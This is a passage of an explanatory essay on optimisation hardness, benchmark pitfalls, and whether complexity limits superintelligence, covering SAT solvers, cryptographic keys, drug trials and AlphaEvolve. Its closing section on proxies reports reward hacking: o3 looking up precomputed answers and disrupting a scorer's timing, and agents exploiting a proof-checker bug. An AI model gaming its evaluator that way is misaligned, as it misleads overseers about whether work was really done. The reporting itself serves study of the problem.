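Both measures depend on the training method. In 2024, Jason Lee and colleagues proved that a gradient method that reuses examples can learn functions such as z³ − 3z from roughly d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The measures also require a formula for the rule the network should learn, which nobody has for a task such as recognising faces. For such tasks, an assessor has to train networks and record how much training they need.

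### How tests mislead

A solver can do well on a benchmark because its developers tuned it to that benchmark. Sala and Müller (2020), in *Benchmarking for Metaheuristic Black-Box Optimization*, recommend developing a method on some functions from a class and testing it on others, as is standard in machine learning. They found that researchers working on black-box optimisers had paid little attention to this precaution. Many of the usual test functions are also artificial and hard to relate to real problems. A thorough comparison is often impractical on the functions where a good optimiser matters most, because evaluating them takes too many resources.

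The precaution is even more important when AI designs the optimiser, because the AI can revise a program many times using the same test results. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had Claude models improve existing SAT solvers over 70 rounds, using only solvers and formulas from the 2024 competition. Their three best solvers then solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 formulas, compared with 334 for that year's official winner on the same computers. Picking the best of several solvers after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage, but even the third-best beat the winner by ten formulas.

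Green and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to write separate SAT solvers for 189 families of formulas. The model received feedback on 80% of the formulas in each family, and the researchers kept the other 20% for testing. They compared each specialised solver with whichever of four competition winners had done best on the training formulas. The specialised solvers won on 121 families, and their PAR-2 scores were about five times better on average when the time for checking proofs was included. Each attempt cost $37 on average. On one family, the specialised solver's score was about 323,000 times better. Anyone who judged those formulas by a general-purpose solver would have greatly overestimated their difficulty.

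The worst result shows how much the choice of test formulas matters. One formula in a family of eleven had its variables renamed and its conditions reordered, and it happened to fall in the test set. The specialist had been built without any such example, and it scored about 10,000 times worse than the general solver. Without that formula, the specialist scored better.

When a language model designs an optimiser for black boxes, the prompt should also leave out the names of the test problems. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers commonly include these names, which gives the model information that a black box would hide. Huang and colleagues left the names out and supplied the code of established optimisers as examples. They compared their method with six others that use language models, testing on two benchmark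 suites, including BBOB, with three language models. Their method had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of suite and model. This is good evidence that example code helps on these suites, but both suites are widely used, so the models may have learned about them in training. The paper also cites evidence that simply sampling many programs from a language model can compete with elaborate ways of evolving them, so a fair test should include that baseline.

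The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. AutoSAT, by Sun and colleagues, uses language models to redesign parts of a SAT solver. It beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets but beat the stronger Kissat on only four.

Tests can also mislead when nobody knows the true maximum. If the target is the best known value, a run may count as a success even though much better values exist. For example, Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten problems on which its local search improved on the best known solution. The problems come from MIPLIB, a standard library of problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. An assessor should therefore state the target as a number and, where possible, report the distance to a proved bound.

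A third mistake is to treat a function that is hard for one method as hard for all. MIPLIB labels its problems "easy", "hard" or "open", and these labels change as solvers improve. An update in April 2024 moved 30 problems from "hard" to "easy".

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that Dmitry Rybin gave five MIPLIB problems to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The model proved that the best known solutions to three open problems were optimal, in 11, 20 and 34 minutes. A leading commercial solver had found one of those solutions in 2019 after about 11 hours, but had not proved it optimal. The model found a better solution and a tighter bound for a fourth problem, and made no progress on the fifth in 150 minutes. In Rybin's wider set of experiments, the model wrote methods specific to each problem and combined them with existing solvers.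 A test that uses only standard solvers with their usual settings can therefore greatly overestimate how hard a function is for an optimiser that can write its own methods.

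## Judging what a powerful optimiser could achieve

Test runs measure the optimisers people have today, but many claims about AI concern optimisers that nobody can run yet. Some people expect a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person or organisation, to cure every disease, while others expect some problems to be too hard for it to solve. Lower bounds can settle some of these disputes because they also apply to methods nobody has thought of.

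### Testing a claim in five steps

An assessor can test a claim that an AI could, or could not, do something as follows:

1. Write the goal as an objective function. "Cure ageing" isn't one until somebody says what the inputs are and which number should rise.
2. State the access and the target. An AI that can read a function's code may need no evaluations, and getting within 1% of the maximum may be easy when finding the exact maximum isn't.
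3. Find the strongest lower bound that covers this access and target. A bound on methods that flip random switches says nothing about an AI that has the wiring list. A bound that people merely believe can also fail, as the one on multiplication did in 2026.
4. Ask what knowledge could replace search. Each bit of knowledge about where the maximum lies halves the number of candidates. An AI might get such knowledge from theory, from old data or from the function's code.
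5. Price the remaining evaluations in time and money, and ask how many can run at once.

How long an evaluation takes can matter more than any other factor. The table shows how far an optimiser would get by guessing for ten years, running one evaluation at a time.

| Time per evaluation | Evaluations in ten years | Rarity of a target that takes this many guesses on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−18) seconds | 3 × 10^26 | 88 bits |
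| A microsecond | 3 × 10^14 | 48 bits |
| A day | 3,650 | 12 bits |
| Three years | 3 | 1.6 bits |

Running a thousand evaluations at once adds ten bits to each row.

If a lower bound exceeds the available resources, the AI can't reach the target with the stated access. If no bound applies, the question stays open, and anyone who says the AI could reach the target still has to point to a method. For example, there is no good reason to believe that no AI could ever plan the shortest route through 2,000 particular delivery stops. The AI can see the whole map, measuring a route takes microseconds, and NP-hardness doesn't apply to a single map. Solvers have also found the shortest routes on far larger maps.

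### The argument that hardness limits superintelligence

According to one popular argument, computational complexity leaves superintelligence little room to outdo people. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam applies this argument to machines that design their own successors. He notes that even the fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry take a number of steps that grows with the square of the problem's size, and supposes that designing intelligence is similar. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. That successor could design one only about 19% more intelligent than itself, because the fourth root of 2 is about 1.19. The successive gains are 2 raised to the powers ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and these powers add up to 1, so all the gains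 together would only double the first AI's intelligence.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a broader version of the argument from Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so Myhrvold expects that, at least for now, people who can make progress on them won't run out of work.

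The engineer Keith Adams restated the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (April 2026). Adams objects that debates about superintelligence rest on "intelligence", a word with no technical definition, whereas complexity theory sets limits on every possible program, however clever. Adams's examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, satisfying a logical formula and filling a knapsack. Adams concludes that fear of superintelligence doesn't justify extreme measures such as banning whole branches of research, and that people who want to restrain an AI should instead build the obstacles out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

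The examples are too weak to support the conclusion, because people often solve large instances of all three problems exactly or almost exactly. Cryptographers can't rely on NP-hardness either, since it guarantees only that some instances are hard, and a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. An obstacle for an AI would also have to be hard in almost every case.

Computer science does have a concept of intelligence, which Adams is also too quick to deny. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses one that two of its authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on tasks that have shorter programs. Nobody can compute this score, so we can't use it to tell what a particular AI could do.

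Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that computational complexity limits superintelligence, as do the speed of light, imperfect measurements and the time experiments take. For example, a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching an impossibly large tree of moves. But they consider such results "quite vacuous" as predictions, because a program can play extremely well without playing perfectly. A more useful result would show that a problem is hard to solve exactly and has no good approximation, which they say theorists understand much less about. Johan Håstad's theorem on MAX-3SAT is a result of that kind, but it too concerns the worst instances.

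### Replies to each premise

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen sets out the argument as a chain of premises. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are in hard classes, and no agent can solve a hard task unless the task is small. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than its rivals. This brings only slightly greater rewards, which have only small long-term effects, even when added up across all AIs. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows but disputes most of the premises.

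The first premise wrongly applies worst-case proofs to the tasks people actually face. An agent can often accept an approximation or use a method that works well on typical inputs. For example, quicksort takes on the order of n² steps to sort the worst lists of n items, while merge sort never takes more than order n log n. Programmers often prefer quicksort anyway because it is usually faster. Chess and Go, which Myhrvold cites as examples of AI's success, are also hard in the theorists' sense.

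An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot can follow barcodes on the floor to make up for seeing less well than a human worker. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

This reply doesn't always hold, because people sometimes want the exact optimum. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, observes that asking for an optimal solution often leads to the hard instances. The Korean bar tour fits this pattern, since proving that it was the shortest took far more work than finding it.

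Branwen disputes the claim that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems, because growth rates leave out constant factors and resources. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and an agent can buy more computers. How much this helps depends on how fast the required computation grows with problem size. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, effective compute would be 10^10 times as large.

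| Steps the method needs | What 10^10 times as much computing allows |
|---|---|
| n² | Problems 100,000 times as large |
| n³ | Problems about 2,150 times as large |
| 2^n | 33 more switches |

So the premise is roughly right about exhaustive search and badly wrong about methods that take polynomial time.

Naam's ceiling also depends on the assumption that each AI gets one fixed round of design work, which makes each gain the square root of the one before. Suppose instead that work accumulates across generations, that reaching intelligence level I takes I² units of work in total, and that an AI at level I does I units a year. The level then rises by half a unit a year without limit. This is not an explosion, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the AI's hardware also grows in proportion to its level, it does I² units a year, and the level doubles every 1.4 years.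 None of these models is evidence about real AI research, but they show that a square law doesn't by itself imply a ceiling.

Branwen also argues that small advantages can bring large rewards. A shipping company that removed the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes could gain a great deal, because its profit margin may be only a few per cent of revenue. Small advantages also accumulate. Branwen calculates from player ratings that a 2016 chess program would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, if draws are ignored, but 99.8% of five-game matches. Software is also easy to copy, so even AIs no better than people at any single task could change the world if there were billions of them.

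Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, points out that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all digital computers and plausibly to human brains as well. He adds that to defeat humanity, robots would need only imperfect rules of thumb that work better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution, not a fast method for every problem in NP. This is a strong reply to the view that complexity will keep AI near the human level. It doesn't show that an AI could do any particular thing, since an agent can be far better than people at a task and still fail at it.

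### Which replies fail against proved bounds

Most of these replies fail against a needle function in a black box, where the lower bound doesn't depend on any conjecture.

| Reply | Does it help with a needle in a black box? |
|---|---|
| Accept an approximation | No, because every other input has the same value |
| Rely on typical cases | No, if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere |
| Use better rules of thumb than people | No, because every order of trying inputs is equally good on average |
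| Use faster or more computers | A little, since doubling the speed allows one more switch |
| Change the problem | Yes, because the bound no longer applies |
| Profit from a small advantage | Only if the advantage is in evaluations, or in knowledge of where the needle is |

Even if a bound has been proved, some of the replies still apply when it covers only a narrow task. A proof of VP ≠ VNP, for example, would cover only exact computation of the permanent. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time method that uses random choices to estimate the permanent to within 1%, or any other fixed percentage, when no entry in the table is negative. An assessor therefore has to check which task a bound covers as well as how strong its proof is.

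### Guessing a 128-bit key

Suppose someone claims that no AI could read a message encrypted with a 128-bit key. If the AI has some other messages in both plain and encrypted form, the natural objective function is 1 for the key that turns each plain message into its encrypted form and 0 for every other key. This is a needle function with about 3.4 × 10^38 inputs.

An AI that can only try keys needs an average of 1.7 × 10^38 tries to find a 128-bit key. At 10^18 tries a second, this takes about 5 × 10^12 years, or roughly 400 times the age of the universe. The chance of success within ten years is about one in a trillion. Greater intelligence doesn't improve these odds if the key was chosen at random and the AI learns only whether each try worked.

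Quantum search weakens this bound considerably. Grover's algorithm would need about 1.4 × 10^19 steps, or about 460 years at a billion steps a second. Dividing the keys among a million quantum computers would make the search only a thousand times faster, so it would take about five and a half months. A 256-bit key restores the margin of safety, because a single quantum computer would then need about 10^22 years.

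But the bound assumes a black box, and the code of most modern ciphers is public. If each bit of the encrypted message depended only on whether the sum of certain key bits was odd or even, as in the lamp puzzles, Gaussian elimination could find the key in about two million steps. Designers include steps that break this pattern. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues published a shortcut against AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, but it reduces the work only by a factor of about four. Nobody has proved that there isn't a much better one. Our confidence that the cipher would resist an AI that can read its code is therefore based on many failed attacks, which are good evidence but much weaker than a proof.

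The AI could also avoid the problem instead of solving it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used or could use to get round encryption, such as planting devices in computers on their way to customers, exploiting bugs in software and obtaining keys through the courts. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* expects some ciphers to hold even against a superintelligence but doubts that this would limit what the AI could achieve in the world. It is therefore sound to claim that no AI could find this key by trying keys, but claiming that no AI could read the message requires evidence about the computers and people that handle it.

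### Finding a drug

In drug design, the input is a molecule and its dose, and the value is how much patients benefit. There is no minimum number of candidates that an AI must test. With enough knowledge of biology, it could in principle choose a good drug on the first attempt.

The last evaluation is slow because it is a trial on people. Rentosertib is a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. On 9 September 2026 the company gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval. Its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), reports that the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

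Better predictions save time mainly by avoiding failed trials. Suppose a trial takes three years, and a firm runs one at a time until a drug works. If one candidate in ten works, the firm waits 30 years on average. If AI raises this to one in two, the average falls to six years, and perfect predictions would bring it down to three. The firm can run several trials at once if it has the money and the patients, but each still takes three years. Trials could be shorter only if regulators accepted an earlier sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, which might not reflect how patients do in the end.

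Scientists already report a related bottleneck. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These answers are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit what one would expect if AI reduces the effort of producing ideas faster than the effort of testing them.

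Computer simulations can replace some experiments. But according to Genewein and colleagues, nobody can simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough over long periods, so tests on them have to run in real time. A faster AI doesn't shorten these tests, though a better one may need fewer of them.

### What AI-driven search has achieved

AI has made the most visible progress on functions that can be evaluated exactly with little compute. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that combines language models with automatic evaluators. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. The language models propose changes, the evaluators run and score each new program, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes.

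On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*. These percentages are more informative than a list of records because they include the problems on which AlphaEvolve found nothing new. In Google's operations, it found a scheduling rule that freed up 0.7% of computing capacity, and it also cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%.

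Some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical gains were as small as possible. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know one another or thirteen who are all strangers. Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* reports that AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on this number from 60 to 61, and the lower bounds on four other Ramsey numbers by one each. To prove such a bound, the system only has to produce one network that contains neither kind of group, which a computer can check.

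*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses the same approach to fit as many 1s as possible into tables of 0s and 1s without creating certain forbidden patterns. It uses this kind of search because it had proved particularly effective at finding complex constructions.

AlphaEvolve's language models only propose candidates within a search loop that people designed. Some of its successors let the AI control the search as well. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent decides what to try next, and a separate program scores the results. The system periodically clears the agent's working memory, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas.

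The largest gains in 2026 came from designing programs for quantum computers. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) gave five problems to teams of agents running on Gemini 4. For four of the problems, the score to minimise was the number of *qubits*, the quantum computer's units of memory, multiplied by the number of operations of a particularly resource-intensive kind. The agents had to prove in Lean that each program was correct and that its score was no higher than they stated.

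| Task | Reduction in cost from the best earlier design |
|---|---|
| Calculating an arcsine | More than 290 times |
| Simulating how fusion fuel slows a fast particle | 11.8 times |
| Simulating a molecule's response to light | 8.2 times |
| Finding energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 2.5 times |

The arcsine result shows how much fast evaluation can help. The agents first searched only circuits that an ordinary computer could check within seconds, and cut the cost by a factor of about 260. They then searched a wider range of circuits that needed Lean proofs, which lowered the remaining cost by another 11%. The first stage may also have taken the easiest gains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fast evaluation.

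In the fusion task, the agents gained most from reading the problem. The earlier design allowed for every state the qubits could represent, including physically impossible ones. By the Pauli exclusion principle, at most two electrons can occupy the same point. The agents rewrote the calculation to use this fact, and the new program needs about a thirteenth as many steps, though each step takes about 1.4 times as much computation. An optimiser given only the amount of computation each design needs would have had no information pointing to this rule.

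The fifth problem was a version of Grover's search in which the computer can make several queries at once. When there were several marked items, the agents found faster methods, by a factor of up to 2.57 when the task was to find them all. With only one marked item, as in the search for a key, they matched the best published methods. This is expected, because the proved lower bound for a single marked item rules out a large improvement.

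Claude Mythos 5 has produced even larger reductions. In The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, the model's circuits used fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive operations than the best published designs on seven of eight tasks. Combined resource use fell by factors of 4.1 to more than 9,100. The largest reduction probably reflects the inefficiency of the earlier design as much as the AI's ability, since nobody can improve a nearly optimal circuit that much. Without lower bounds for these tasks, we cannot tell how much further resource use could fall.

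In all these cases a computer could score a candidate without an experiment, and the AI could read a precise description of the task. Most of the scores also gave credit for partial progress. For example, a slightly more efficient circuit gets a slightly better score. So the results are good evidence about other functions with these properties. They are much weaker evidence about drugs, where getting the final score takes years, and no evidence that AI can find a cryptographic key by guessing.

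### When the function is only a proxy

People often can't write down what they want, so they write a *proxy*, a function they expect to rise and fall with the real goal. Maximising the proxy can be harder or easier than reaching the goal. For example, a firm that wants cheap deliveries but asks for a provably shortest route has set a harder task than necessary.

A flaw in the proxy can make the task as written much easier than the intended one. Suppose one program in a trillion solves a problem, and one in a million triggers a bug in the evaluator that gives it full marks. Random search will then find about a million false solutions for every real one. More searching doesn't help, because both get full marks. An AI that can read the evaluator's code may find the bug even sooner.

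METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 tried to exploit the scoring in about 30% of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of 1,087 runs on a broader set. METR thought this was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the first set but usually not in the second. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of access alone. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program instead looked up the answer that the scorer had already computed, and stopped the scorer from timing it properly.

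Later systems have found similar flaws. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that programs in AlphaEvolve's search sometimes get a high score by returning an unexpected type of output. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but could not stop it.

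Shirobokov and colleagues guarded against this by fixing the definitions and the statements to be proved before the search began. A separate program then confirmed that the agents had not changed them or added assumptions. This prevents one kind of flaw, but people still have to check that the fixed statements describe what they want. Even the score in these quantum tasks is a proxy. The Vanguard USA notes that the resources a circuit needs in practice also depend on how the hardware connects its qubits, on scheduling and on error correction, so the circuit with the lowest score may not need the fewest resources to run.
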